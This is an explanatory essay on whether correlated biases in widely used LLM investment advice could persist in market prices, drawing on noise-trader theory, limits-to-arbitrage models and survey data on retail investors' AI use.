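# When correlated biases from widely used AI systems persist in market prices

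## What it takes for an AI model's bias to reach a market price

Large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems that learn from text and answer questions. Many individual investors now ask them which shares to buy and sell, and most use one of the same few models. A human adviser who favors large technology companies too much misleads a few hundred clients, while a model with the same bias can give the same bad answer to millions of people in the same week. A shared bias is an error that several models make in the same direction, or that one model repeats for all its users.

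Share prices depend on the orders of everyone who trades, and some traders make money by finding other people's mistakes and betting against them. If they quickly bet against a shared bias, the people who follow it lose some money, but the bias barely affects the price. If they can't or won't, a company's shares can stay too expensive or too cheap for months, and everyone who trades them in that time does so at the wrong price, including people who don't follow the bias.

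### A stock worth $100

Suppose a company's shares will pay their owners cash over the years, mostly as dividends. The fundamental value of a share is what that cash is worth today, given how much an investor can expect and how risky it is. The mispricing is the gap between the share's price and its fundamental value. If the fundamental value is $100 and the price is $102, the mispricing is $2. Nobody observes fundamental value directly, which complicates all the evidence on mispricing, because researchers need an estimate of the right price to show that the actual price is wrong.

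Suppose a popular chatbot overrates the company, and on one day the chatbot's users place orders to buy 60,000 shares and to sell 40,000. Their order imbalance, meaning buy orders minus sell orders as a share of the total, is 20,000 out of 100,000, or 20%. (Every completed trade has a buyer and a seller, so the measure only makes sense for one group of traders, or for the orders whose senders wanted to trade at once.) Other traders have to supply the extra 20,000 shares, and they usually want a slightly higher price for them. Price impact is how far the price moves for a given amount of net buying. If every ten percentage points of imbalance add $1, the price rises from $100 to $102 by the end of the day.

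The chatbot's users in this example are noise traders. In the economist Fischer Black's phrase, they trade "on noise as if it were information". In *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha*, Alsahli (2026) applies this phrase to people who let a chatbot do their analysis. Alsahli expects them to use sound methods, but all in the same way and without knowing when the methods stop working.

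An arbitrageur, a better-informed trader who thinks the share is worth $100, takes the other side. She borrows shares and sells them at $102, planning to buy them back at $100. Her selling helps push the price down. But if a second wave of chatbot users pushes the price up to $110 first, she is down $8 a share instead of making the $2 she expected.

### Four conditions for a lasting error

For the chatbot's mistake to stay in the price, four things have to be true together.

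1. The models share a bias. If one popular model overrates the stock and another underrates it, their users mostly trade with each other and the price stays near $100. Researchers can test this directly: they put the same investment questions to many models and compare the mistakes.
2. Investors act on it. Brokerage records are the best evidence here, because they show orders. Surveys show only what people say they do.
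3. Their net demand moves the price. An extra 20,000 shares may push up a small company's price and disappear without trace in the trading of a giant. ChatGPT outages bear on this condition, since they let researchers compare the market with and without the adviser. Simulated markets bear on it less, because whoever builds the simulation also chooses the price impact.
4. Nobody with enough capital trades it away. Part of the evidence is theory. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, modelled how the unpredictability of noise traders deters arbitrageurs from betting heavily against them. The rest comes from fund holdings and flows, which show whether professionals sold what the chatbot users were buying.

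Strong evidence that one condition holds does little to show that the others do. Ten models may make the same mistake in a laboratory test without anyone trading on it. Chatbot users may push a price up on Monday, but arbitrageurs may push it back down by Wednesday.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market to study LLM traders, and the third condition takes a simple form there. Each round, the new price equals the old price plus δ × (shares bought − shares sold)/N, where N is the number of traders and δ is the price impact. δ is small in a deep market, which absorbs large orders with little price movement, and large in a thin one. Under this rule, only net demand moves the price, so a million chatbot users who split evenly between buying and selling would leave it unchanged.

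### Why correlation matters more than the size of the errors

Most investors misjudge the value of most shares, whether or not they use a chatbot. Prices can still be roughly right because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. How well these errors cancel depends on the error correlation, ρ, which measures how closely two investors' mistakes move together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

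Suppose N investors each estimate the value of the stock. Each estimate misses by an error that averages zero over many stocks and days and has variance σ², and any two investors' errors have correlation ρ. To find the variance of the average error, start with the sum of the errors. It contains N variance terms of σ² each, one per investor, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of investors. Dividing by N² gives

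Var(average error) = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Ross and colleagues use the same expression for the part of traders' behaviour that does not respond to the gap between price and value. The term (1 − ρ)σ²/N approaches zero as the number of investors, N, grows. The term ρσ² does not depend on N, so adding investors cannot bring the expression below ρσ².

If a million investors are each typically off by $20 on the $100 stock, σ² is 400. With ρ = 0, the variance of their average is 400/1,000,000 = 0.0004, and its typical error is the square root of that, or 2 cents. With ρ = 0.1, which most people would call a weak correlation, the variance is 0.00036 + 40 and the typical error is $6.32, about 316 times as large. The average of just ten independent investors would have about the same typical error.

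Making each investor more accurate improves the crowd's average estimate much less than one would hope. If everyone's typical error falls from $20 to $10 but the correlation between their errors, ρ, stays at 0.1, the average is still off by $3.16. A chatbot could therefore halve each user's typical error and still leave the average far less accurate than when their errors were independent.

That comparison makes markets before chatbots look better than they were. Investors have always read the same newspapers and shared the same moods, so their errors were never independent, and the relevant question is how much AI adds to ρ. Ross and colleagues put the correlation between models at about a half in a test of seven LLMs. The correlation between investors is lower because two users of the same model may word their questions differently and get different answers, though how much lower is an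 empirical question.

The formula also leaves out constant bias. If a model always overvalues a certain kind of company by $5, its users' average error includes the full $5, no matter how many users there are.

### Imitation, a common adviser and correct news

Herding is the usual word for investors trading in the same direction at the same time. The term doesn't specify the cause, which matters a great deal when investors use AI advice.

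Imitation is one cause of bubbles. An investor sees others buying, supposes they know something, and buys too, perhaps despite having better information herself. Hansen and Lee (2025) ran LLMs through versions of classic laboratory experiments on this behaviour in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper. The models imitated others less than human participants had, so Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles caused by imitation.

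That result is reassuring about imitation, but it doesn't cover people who share an adviser. A million people can each consult the same model in private, know nothing of one another, and place the same order. Alsahli regards this kind of crowd as new because it forms around a tool instead of a rumour or a mood. Consulting a second app doesn't always provide an independent opinion. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, a 2026 paper on automated wealth management, points out that several consumer products run on the same underlying models, so it treats market shares by brand as an underestimate of the true concentration.

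Investors may also agree because they are right. Suppose the company wins a contract that adds $20 a share to its value. If the shares trade at $100, any competent model will recommend buying, and the one-sided orders will bring the price to its correct value of $120 faster than if the models disagreed. In simulations by Ross and colleagues, adding LLM traders brought the price closer to fundamental value when their information was accurate, and drove it further away when they all read the same false commentary.

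A large order imbalance among chatbot users therefore does not prove bias. Later prices are better evidence, because a rise based on correct news should last, while a rise based on a mistake should eventually reverse as the expected cash fails to arrive or arbitrageurs trade against it. This test is least reliable for mispricings that last for years. Researchers who examine only a few months of prices will find no reversal and may mistake the error for information.

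### How many investors ask, and how many trade

Survey estimates of the share of investors who use AI range from about a tenth to three quarters. Much of the variation comes from whom the pollsters asked and what they counted as use.

Surveys that ask broadly about AI use report high figures. SoFi's *AI investing survey 2026* (2026), from a US online finance company, found that three in four investors ask AI investing questions, and that 86% of those users had made at least one decision based on its answers. HSBC's *The Trust Threshold* (2026) surveyed 9,993 people in ten markets with at least $100,000 to invest and found that 73% used AI for finance and investment. Among the American respondents, 57% did. The financial website Investing.com polled 938 US investors, and Crowdfund Insider's *Survey Indicates Majority of Retail Investors Using AI to Guide Decisions* (2026) reports that 24%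 used AI tools regularly, 27% used them occasionally and 11% had tried them once or twice. The total of 62% therefore includes many people who barely use AI.

The figures are lower when the survey questions are narrower. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) cites 19% of retail (individual) investors across 13 countries, and 30% in the United States, as using AI to select or change investments. In Britain, the fund manager Fidelity International found 23%, according to International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions*. The pollster YouGov found that 14% of 854 Americans who invest without an adviser, drawn from a nationally representative sample in June 2026, used AI to learn about investments. The French market regulator, the AMF, found that 59% of the holders of investment products it surveyed never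 used AI to guide or modify their investments, 33% did occasionally and 8% did frequently.

The possible error grows in proportion to the share of investors who follow AI, so these differences matter. If a fraction α of investors follow AI, their errors have a correlation ρ of 0.1, and everyone else errs independently, the crowd's variance cannot fall below α²ρσ². For the $100 stock, the crowd's average would typically be off by about $0.89 with YouGov's 14% and about $4.74 with SoFi's 75%. Both figures assume that every user acts on the advice and that all investors have equal sums at stake, and neither assumption is close to true. Young people use AI most (25% of Generation Z in YouGov's sample, 4% of baby boomers) and tend to have less money invested, but HSBC found heavier use among its richest respondents.

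The larger reduction in a bias's effect on prices comes from people who consult AI without trading on its answers. HSBC's survey provides a rough measure of this. Of the affluent investors polled, 73% used AI for finance, 32% named it as a source of their last investment idea, and 12% (7% in the United States) said it had influenced their last decision more than anything else. Many questions need not lead to a trade. In SoFi's survey, the five most common reasons for using AI included looking up investment terms and learning the basics of investing.

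An investor who buys a share after consulting a chatbot may have already decided to buy it. In a poll for HSBC, 31% of respondents used AI to get a second opinion on their own ideas. A chatbot's bias affects prices only through trades that investors would not otherwise have made. Some of those trades would still have little effect on the price of any one share. If a chatbot steers an investor into a broad fund, for example, the money is spread over hundreds of companies.

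Little money can yet be shown to follow an AI model's picks. Finance Magnates' *Retail Investors Put $27 Million Into Claude Trading Portfolio After 19% Gain* reports that nearly 52,000 investors have about $200 million in seven portfolios that copy AI-assisted picks, a tiny share of a US stock market worth tens of trillions. But brokers are making it easier to trade on an AI assistant's answers. Scalable Capital, a German bank, began letting customers connect outside assistants such as ChatGPT to their live accounts on August 25, according to PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants*. Among US brokers, Robinhood restricts the AI to a separate account, and Interactive Brokers lets it advise but not trade.

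## Theory: how shared mistakes survive against informed traders

For a long time, economists thought they could ignore mistaken traders because such traders lose money. Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of this argument in a 1953 essay on exchange rates. Speculators can push a price away from fundamental value only if they tend to buy when it is already too high or sell when it is already too low. People who do that lose money to whoever trades the other way. If chatbot users buy the $100 stock at $102 and later sell it at $100, they lose $2 a share to the arbitrageur.

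Two claims suggest that shared mistakes should not last in market prices. The first is that informed traders shrink an error by betting against it, and the second is that people who make errors eventually become too poor to matter. The second claim fits AI advice badly, because the losses fall on the user rather than the adviser. Someone who loses money by following a chatbot may give up trading, but the chatbot goes on giving the same answer to new customers. De Long and colleagues jokingly call the steady arrival of new noise traders a "P. T. Barnum rule".

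Friedman's conclusion can fail even when speculators fully understand the market. In *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation*, Ljungqvist constructed a case in which currency speculators make exchange rates more volatile by buying strong currencies and selling weak ones. This result depends on persistent shocks to money growth; when the shocks are temporary, the speculators steady the exchange rate, as Friedman expected.

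### Black's account of noise

Black (1986), in *Noise*, agreed that noise traders as a group lose money most of the time, but he thought markets couldn't do without them. Someone with private information about a company knows that whoever takes the other side probably has information too, and that one of them must be wrong. If everyone reasoned this way, hardly anyone would trade individual shares. Noise traders trade anyway, so others can profit from researching companies and taking the other side. But noise traders' errors also enter the price, and in Black's account, more noise trading makes prices less accurate even though it attracts more informed trading.

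Informed traders don't remove all the noise from prices because bigger positions carry more risk, and their information gives them an edge but doesn't guarantee a profit. They also can't be sure they aren't trading on noise themselves, since the price may already reflect what they know. They trade more aggressively as a price moves further from value, but often the price returns too slowly for anyone to notice. Black proposed calling a market efficient if the price is between half and twice value, so a stock worth $100 could trade at $60 or $190. He guessed that almost all markets meet this definition at least 90% of the time.

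Black attributed mispricing to many unrelated causes and wrote that no single factor makes share prices stray from value. That was reasonable for investors who got their mistaken ideas from different sources. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could be such a factor.

### The noise-trader model

Black made his argument in words. In a 1990 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*, De Long and colleagues modeled a small economy in which one can calculate how far prices stray.

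The model has two assets that pay the same certain dividend, r, every year forever. If r is 5%, each unit pays 5 cents a year. Investors can always exchange a unit of the safe asset for $1 of goods, so its price stays at $1. Nobody can create or redeem the other asset, the "unsafe" one, and there is one unit of it per investor. Its fundamental value is also $1, but its price is whatever buyers will pay.

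Investors live for two periods, each a year in this example. They buy when young and sell everything to the next generation when old, so every buyer must consider what next year's buyers will think. This short life stands in for pressures on real investors. If a pension fund reviews its money managers every three years, a manager whose bet will pay off in the sixth year may lose the account before then.

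A share μ of the young are noise traders, and the rest are informed investors who understand the economy perfectly. The noise traders overestimate next year's price by m_t, a fresh draw each year from a normal distribution with mean m* and variance σ_m². De Long and colleagues call this misperception ρ_t, but ρ already means error correlation here. Everyone has the same risk aversion, γ, and values a portfolio at its expected payoff minus γ times the variance of that payoff.

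A unit of the unsafe asset costs p_t today and pays r plus next year's price, p_{t+1}. The same money in the safe asset would grow to (1 + r)p_t. If V is the variance of next year's price, the best holding for an informed investor is

[r + E(p_{t+1}) − (1 + r)p_t] / (2γV)

and a noise trader holds m_t/(2γV) more than that. Holdings must average one unit per person, which gives

p_t = [r + E(p_{t+1}) − 2γV + μm_t] / (1 + r)

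Since each year's misperception is a fresh draw, the expected price is the same every year. Taking averages on both sides gives an average price of 1 + μm*/r − 2γV/r, and the actual price moves around it by μ(m_t − m*)/(1 + r). So V equals μ²σ_m²/(1 + r)², and the full pricing equation is

p_t = 1 + μ(m_t − m*)/(1 + r) + μm*/r − 2γμ²σ_m²/[r(1 + r)²]

The 1 is fundamental value. The next term is the effect of this year's mood, which puts the price above its average when noise traders are more optimistic than usual. The term μm*/r comes from their usual optimism. It is divided by r because the optimism recurs every year, so today's buyers pay more knowing that next year's buyers will overpay too.

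The last term lowers the price because next year's noise traders may turn pessimistic, and investors want compensation for that risk. The dividends are certain, so noise traders are the only source of risk in this economy. De Long and colleagues say they "create their own space", because informed investors would bet unlimited amounts against them if the risk were absent.

### A worked example

Suppose a fifth of investors (μ = 0.2) follow a chatbot that overestimates next year's price by 1 cent on average (m* = 0.01), with a standard deviation of 5 cents (σ_m = 0.05), and that γ = 1.

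- The lasting overpricing is 0.2 × 0.01/0.05 = 0.04, or 4 cents.
- The discount for risk is 2 × 0.04 × 0.0025/(0.05 × 1.1025) = 0.0036, or about 0.4 cents.
- The typical swing from year to year is 0.2 × 0.05/1.05 = 0.0095, or about 1 cent.

The asset therefore sells for $1.036 on average and is usually within a cent or so of that. A 1-cent mistake by a fifth of investors raises the price by 4 cents because the average investor overestimates the annual payoff by 0.2 cents, and 0.2 cents a year forever is worth 4 cents at an interest rate of 5%.

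The share μ should be calculated only among investors who respond to prices. Alsahli cites an estimate that passive strategies, such as index funds, own roughly a third of the US stock market. If a third of the investors in the example held their one unit whatever the price, the chatbot's followers would make up 30% of the remaining investors, and the lasting overpricing would rise from 4 cents to 6 cents.

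Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, derive how to average the biases of several AI models in a simple market where all active traders respond equally to price. The average weights each model family's valuation error by the share of active traders who use that family. A popular model whose users seldom trade may therefore affect the average less than a niche model whose users trade every day.

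De Long and colleagues treat all noise traders as identical, so their errors have a correlation of 1. Suppose instead that N = 1 million chatbot users each have errors with a standard deviation of σ = 5 cents, and that any two users' errors have correlation ρ. Each user's demand is proportional to their error, so the errors affect the price only through their average, which again has variance (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

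| Correlation between users' errors | Standard deviation of the average error, σ_m | Typical price swing | Discount for risk | Lasting overpricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cents | 0.95 cents | 0.36 cents | 4 cents |
| 0.1 | 1.6 cents | 0.30 cents | 0.04 cents | 4 cents |
| 0 | 0.005 cents | 0.001 cents | almost nothing | 4 cents |

Independence removes the swings and the discount, but not the overpricing from the 1-cent bias that all users share.

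### Who earns more, and who survives

Friedman's long-run claim needs noise traders to earn less than informed investors. De Long and colleagues found that they can earn more. The expected difference, per person per year, is

m* − (1 + r)²(m*² + σ_m²)/(2γμσ_m²)

Optimistic noise traders hold more of the unsafe asset, so if noise-trader risk has made it cheap, they collect more of the reward for holding it. But their optimism raises the price they pay, and they buy most when other noise traders are also buying, just before the price tends to fall back. Their expected returns can exceed those of informed traders only if they are optimistic on average, but not too optimistic, and the unsafe asset sells for less than its fundamental value on average.

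The example fails this test because the average price of $1.036 is above $1. The formula gives 0.01 − 2.87, an expected shortfall of $2.86 a year for each chatbot user, on an asset worth $1. This shortfall is unrealistically large because the asset has almost no risk, so both sides make very large bets. In an average year each user holds 45 units and each informed investor is short 10, although only one unit per person exists. Greater risk aversion would shrink the bets, but users would come out ahead only with γ above about 287, and at that level the average price has fallen to zero.

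Shares of real companies carry ordinary business risk. De Long and colleagues add this risk in an extension, and it changes the answer. Suppose the dividend still averages 5 cents but has a standard deviation of 5 cents, and the chatbot's bias is a constant 1 cent. Without the chatbot, the asset would sell for 90 cents, because investors dislike the uncertain dividend. With the chatbot, it sells for 94 cents, and each user holds 2.6 units while each informed investor holds 0.6. A unit is still expected to pay 0.3 cents a year more than the same money in the safe asset. Each user can therefore expect to earn 0.6 cents a year more than an informed investor from the two extra units, so Friedman's mechanism isn't making these users poorer.

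They are still worse off. At γ = 1, they earn 0.6 cents of extra return a year, but the extra risk costs them the equivalent of 1.6 cents. An informed investor could also hold 2.6 units but chooses not to.

Higher average returns could help a mistaken strategy spread. In De Long and colleagues' model, noise traders never die out if dividends are risky and newcomers copy whichever strategy recently earned more, without adjusting for risk. If newcomers instead copy whichever strategy left people better off after allowing for risk, noise traders dwindle towards nothing. According to the Finance Magnates headline, investors put $27 million into a Claude portfolio after a 19% gain, which looks more like the first kind of copying.

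Later studies disagree about whether irrational traders survive. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The survival of noise traders in financial markets*, studied investors who misjudge how variable returns are and have no effect on prices. Such investors can earn more than rational ones and have a probability close to one of eventually owning a large share of all wealth. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2003), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, cite work by Sandroni and by Blume and Easley in which irrational traders do die out when the model determines prices and wealth together and lets people spend as they go.

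Kogan and colleagues distinguished a trader's survival from their influence on prices. In their numerical example, a rational trader and a pessimist share an economy that lasts 400 years, if the parameters are read as annual. By year 100 the rational trader almost certainly owns nearly everything. Yet over a wide range of outcomes, the share price is still about five times as volatile as it would be with rational traders alone. The pessimist keeps betting on disasters, and even a small amount of money can greatly change what investors pay for protection against them. The example is extreme because the pessimist expects the economy to shrink by about 1% a year when its true growth rate is 12%.

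I wouldn't rely much on these results for chatbot users, because they add to their accounts from their wages and the chatbot advising them changes long before compound losses could ruin them.

 

### A bias that stays and a bias that moves

How long a bias lasts matters more over the few years that a shared mistake might distort a price. An AI model may lean the same way with every new user until its developer updates it, and an update can change that lean for everyone on the same day. The pricing equation applies to a bias that changes at random every year, so it needs adjusting for one that persists.

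Suppose 80% of any unusual optimism carries over into the next year. De Long and colleagues' version of the equation for this case puts the typical swing of the price around its average at μσ_m/(1 + r − 0.8), which is 4 cents instead of 1. The swing is larger because the price now reflects both this year's optimism and the optimism buyers expect next year. The discount for risk grows to 2.3 cents, so the average price falls to about $1.017. Informed investors have less reason to bet against the error, since they expect only part of it to disappear before they have to sell.

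A completely constant bias is harder to analyse. As σ_m approaches zero, the equation gives a price of $1.04 with no swings and no discount. But the gap between a user's holdings and an informed investor's, m_t(1 + r)²/(2γμ²σ_m²), grows without limit. In an average year it is 55 units when σ_m is 5 cents and nearly 1,400 when σ_m is 1 cent. Nobody could finance such bets, so the $1.04 isn't a usable prediction, and the actual price depends on what else limits the bets.

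Dividend risk is one such limit. In the earlier example, it kept positions small but left the full 4 cents of overpricing in place, because it discouraged informed investors and chatbot users equally. With twice as many informed investors per chatbot user, μ would fall from a fifth to a ninth and the overpricing to 2.2 cents. If dividends were certain, an investor who never had to close the position could sell the unsafe asset short at $1.04, buy the safe one for $1, use the safe asset's dividends to cover those owed on the unsafe one, and keep the 4 cents. De Long and colleagues note that any investor able to do this could push the price all the way to fundamental value. Real arbitrageurs, however, have to consider their lenders, their clients and the cost of short selling.

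Expecting an update also reduces a bias's effect on the price. Leaving risk aside, a 1-cent bias adds only 0.2 cents to the price if everyone expects it to last one year, and 0.9 cents if they expect it to last five. It adds the full 4 cents only if they expect it to last forever. Frequent updates therefore limit the lasting error if each one removes the old bias. But if each one brings an unpredictable new bias, they bring back the risk that deters arbitrageurs.

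Arbitrageurs can ask a chatbot what it recommends, which they could never do with investor sentiment. This lets them measure its current bias fairly cheaply, but not the bias of its next version. The combined bias of investors who use these models can also shift when no model changes. In simulated markets, Li and Bandyopadhyay found that rewording a company announcement changed which models' agents traded, and therefore which models' errors would affect prices.

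*Listening to the Noise in Financial Markets* (2023) presents a model in which public information about future noise-trader demand can make today's prices reflect fundamental value less accurately.

### Errors across many shares

De Long and colleagues apply their model to the whole stock market for a reason. If noise traders' errors about different companies were unrelated, an arbitrageur could bet against hundreds of them at once, and the risks would largely cancel. Suppose she makes 100 equal bets, each exposed to noise-driven price swings of 10%. If the swings are independent, the typical swing in her whole portfolio is 1%. If their correlation is 0.5, it is 7.1%, and adding more bets hardly reduces it. A chatbot that overrates one small drug company gives her an easy target, while one that overrates the entire technology sector exposes her to a risk she can't spread. (De Long and colleagues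 allow that errors about single companies can also last if trading costs confine each arbitrageur to a few shares.)

The best-known test of this idea uses closed-end funds. A closed-end fund owns a portfolio of shares and has a fixed number of its own shares, which trade on an exchange. The fund won't redeem its shares, so investors who want their money back have to find a buyer. Since the portfolio has a market price, researchers can compare the fund's share price with the value of its holdings without estimating fundamental value. The two often differ widely. In the data assembled for *Investor Sentiment Measures* (Qiu and Welch, 2004), the funds sold at an average discount of around 10%, ranging from a 14% premium at the turn of 1969 to a 25% discount in 1979. An arbitrageur can buy a fund at a discount and sell its holdings short, but she loses money if the discount is wider when she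 has to close the trade.

Charles Lee, Andrei Shleifer and Richard Thaler argued in *Investor Sentiment and the Closed-End Fund Puzzle* (1991) that discounts on closed-end funds follow the mood of individual investors, who own most of these funds. If so, discounts on different funds should move together, and new funds should appear when existing ones sell at a premium or a small discount. Discounts should also narrow when other assets that individuals favour do well. The evidence supported all three predictions. For the third, discounts narrowed when the shares of small companies, which individuals also tend to own, did well. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) applies the same reasoning to ChatGPT outages.

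Chen, Kan and Miller (1993) soon challenged the link with small companies in *Are the Discounts on Closed-End Funds a Sentiment Index?*, pointing out that it was weaker in the later half of the sample and that discounts explained little of small companies' returns. Small companies with few institutional owners also responded much like large companies with many, which is hard to reconcile with a theory about individual investors. Chopra, Lee and colleagues (1993) replied in *Yes, Discounts on Closed-End Funds Are a Sentiment Index* that splitting the sample so finely left too little data for reliable conclusions, and that nothing explains much of the variation in returns.

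Qiu and Welch retested the link with data up to 2002. It had weakened considerably after 1985, and it vanished when they left out Januaries. Changes in the closed-end fund discount were also uncorrelated with the relative returns of shares that institutions avoid, where the mood of individuals ought to matter most. A survey of consumer confidence did better on all these tests. Qiu and Welch concluded that sentiment does affect prices, but that the discount may be the wrong way to measure it.

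## Theory: why arbitrage may be too weak, too late or on the wrong side

The informed investors in De Long and colleagues' model trade with their own money, sell short as easily as they buy, and never have to guess what other informed investors will do. Professional traders have less freedom because they answer to clients and lenders, and they can sometimes earn more by joining a mistaken crowd than by opposing it. Economists use the term "limits to arbitrage" for the costs, risks and funding constraints that stop arbitrageurs from removing a mispricing. These limits differ in how much they apply to AI advice, from fully to hardly at all.

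### Trading with clients' money

An arbitrageur may need more money before two prices converge, even when they are certain to do so. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) imagined two identical futures contracts on German government bonds, trading at DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys the first, sells the second and deposits DM6,500 with the two exchanges. If the Frankfurt price then rises to DM250,000, she must immediately pay the exchange there another DM5,000. If she can't find the money, she has to close the trade at a loss, even though the two prices must eventually meet.

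Most people with the skill to find such trades invest for clients, who rarely understand the trades and so judge the manager by results. When a mispricing widens, clients see only a loss and can't tell whether the manager was unlucky or incompetent. It is therefore reasonable for some to withdraw their money, even though the trade has just become more attractive.

Shleifer and Vishny put this into a model with three dates. An asset is worth V, which the arbitrageurs know and their clients don't. At dates 1 and 2, noise traders underrate it by S1 and S2, and at date 3 everyone learns its value and the price equals V. There is one unit of the asset, so its price is the total amount that people spend on it. Noise traders spend V − S1 at date 1, and arbitrageurs spend D1 out of their funds, F1. At date 2, arbitrageurs spend everything they have left, F2, because the price is certain to recover.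 Therefore

p1 = V − S1 + D1

p2 = V − S2 + F2

F2 = F1 − aD1(1 − p2/p1)

The expression in brackets is the fraction of their investment that the arbitrageurs lose between dates 1 and 2. The number a measures how strongly funding responds to that loss. If a is 1, the funds shrink only by the loss itself, but if a is above 1, clients also withdraw money.

If V = 1, S1 = 0.3, S2 = 0.4 and F1 = D1 = 0.2, the arbitrageurs invest everything at date 1, and the first price is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.90. The second price and the arbitrageurs' loss depend on each other, so they have to be solved together. With a = 1, the equations reduce to p2 = 0.6 + 0.222p2, which gives p2 ≈ 0.77. Shleifer and Vishny's own example uses a = 1.2. The other rows below follow from the same equations.

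| Response of funding to losses, a | Price at date 2 | Arbitrageurs' funds at date 2 | Change in units they hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (they can replace any loss) | 0.80 | 0.20 | +12.5% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.17 | none |
| 1.2 | 0.76 | 0.16 | −4% |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.12 | −25% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0 | −100% |

The noise traders' error grows by 0.1 in every row. With a = 1.2, the price falls by almost 0.14 because the arbitrageurs sell too. They own less of the asset at date 2, when buying offers a return of 31%, than at date 1, when it offered 11%.

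Arbitrageurs who fear such losses also correct less of the error at first. In the example with a = 1.2, they hold back some cash at date 1 if they think the chance of a deeper error is above about 35%. At 50%, they invest 0.174 instead of 0.2, and the date 1 price is 0.87 instead of 0.90.

Clients who withdraw money after losses don't always make mispricing worse. If the price partly recovers, the arbitrageurs' gains attract new money, which speeds up the rest of the recovery. Some funds also prevent clients from withdrawing for a year or more. Shleifer and Vishny replied that lenders can demand repayment sooner than clients can, and that a nervous boss may close a losing position before anyone outside the firm complains. They expected clients to withdraw fastest from newer funds after a series of losses, because established funds have reputations that help them keep clients.

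The mechanism requires arbitrageurs to have less money than it takes to offset the noise traders' error (F1 < S1 and F2 < S2), which may not hold for AI advice. So far, little money has been shown to follow AI models' picks. If the error is small enough for the available funds to offset, the price stays at fundamental value and the arbitrageurs' clients have no loss to react to.

Where the error is larger, AI advice could change how clients behave. Managers often keep their strategies secret, and clients struggle to judge the ones they hear about. A bet against a share that a chatbot overrates is easier to explain, because the manager can show the client the chatbot's answers. But the client may also ask the chatbot whether the bet is wise, and it will probably advise against it.

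### Betting against an overrated share

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the noise traders are pessimists, so arbitrageurs only have to buy. If a chatbot overrates a company, they have to sell instead. Investors who already own the shares can sell them, and for widely held companies that may be enough to correct the price. Everyone else has to borrow shares and sell them short.

The borrower pays a fee for as long as the loan lasts. The fee is usually small, but it rises when many people want to borrow and few owners lend. At 3% a year, shorting the $100 share at $102 costs about $3 a year, so the fee uses up the whole $2 profit if the price takes eight months to fall. The lender can usually demand the shares back at any time, perhaps when the price is at its highest.

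Losses on a short sale also have no upper limit, and the position grows as it loses money. Someone who shorts 1,000 shares at $102 owes shares worth $102,000. If the price climbs to $150, she owes shares worth $150,000 and has to give her broker more collateral. A buyer, by contrast, has less money at stake after the price falls.

Edward Miller argued in 1977 that when short selling is difficult, optimists set the price. Suppose investors' estimates of a share's value range evenly from $80 to $120, and there are only enough shares for a quarter of investors to own one lot each. The most optimistic quarter, who value the share at $110 or more, buy everything, and the price is $110. It stays above the average estimate of $100 because the pessimists can only stay away. If estimates instead range evenly from $60 to $140, the average is unchanged but the price rises to $120.

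In this example, a chatbot's optimism raises the price more than its pessimism lowers it. Suppose slightly more than a quarter of investors follow the chatbot, drawn evenly from across the original $80 to $120 range. If the chatbot values the share at $125, its followers can buy the entire supply, and the price rises from $110 to $125. If it values the share at $75, they stay out and the most optimistic of the other investors own all the shares, so the price falls only to about $107. A chatbot can also make the price more accurate by moving everyone's estimate closer to $100, because this lowers the optimists' estimates and therefore the price.

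The clearest evidence that short-selling constraints matter comes from the technology boom. In March 2000, 3Com, a maker of networking equipment, sold about 5% of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld computers. It planned to give the other 95% to its own shareholders later that year, about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day of trading at about $95, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $140 for the Palm shares alone. It closed at about $82, which implied that the rest of 3Com had a large negative value.

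Investors could see that Palm was mispriced without forecasting profits, and the error made headlines, yet it lasted for weeks. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, studied this and similar cases from 1998 to 2000 and blamed limits on short selling. To exploit the error, investors had to short Palm, but its shares were expensive or impossible to borrow.

The Palm case shows that an obvious mispricing can last, but not that it usually does. Few Palm shares were on the market, so few were available to borrow. If a chatbot overrates one of the largest American companies, short sellers have a huge supply of shares to borrow, and many professional owners can sell. The mispricing is more likely to last if the company is small, newly listed and owned by individual investors.

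### Waiting for other arbitrageurs

A well-funded arbitrageur who can borrow the shares may still prefer to wait. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002), in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, studied traders who discover a mispricing one after another and pay a cost for as long as they bet against it. None is big enough to correct the price alone, so an early seller pays until enough others join her, and she doesn't know how many have noticed the error. If it costs her 25 cents a month to bet against the $102 share, she makes money only if the others arrive within eight months. Each trader faces the same calculation, so the correction comes late even though many know about the error.

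Waiting is even more attractive when the price keeps rising. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003), which models this case, an arbitrageur weighs the gain from owning the overpriced share a little longer against the chance of a crash. If the share beats the interest on safe assets by 2% a month, and a crash would take 20% off its price, owning it pays until the chance of a crash in the coming month reaches 10%. Hedge funds that bought technology shares in the late 1990s are the standard real-world example.

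A speculative bubble requires some traders to buy for the wrong reasons. Levin (2006) explains in *Bubbles and Crashes*, a set of teaching notes on the 2003 model, that standard theory rules out such bubbles if all traders are rational and start from the same beliefs. Followers of a biased chatbot could be the mistaken buyers, and poor coordination among arbitrageurs would then let the pricing error grow.

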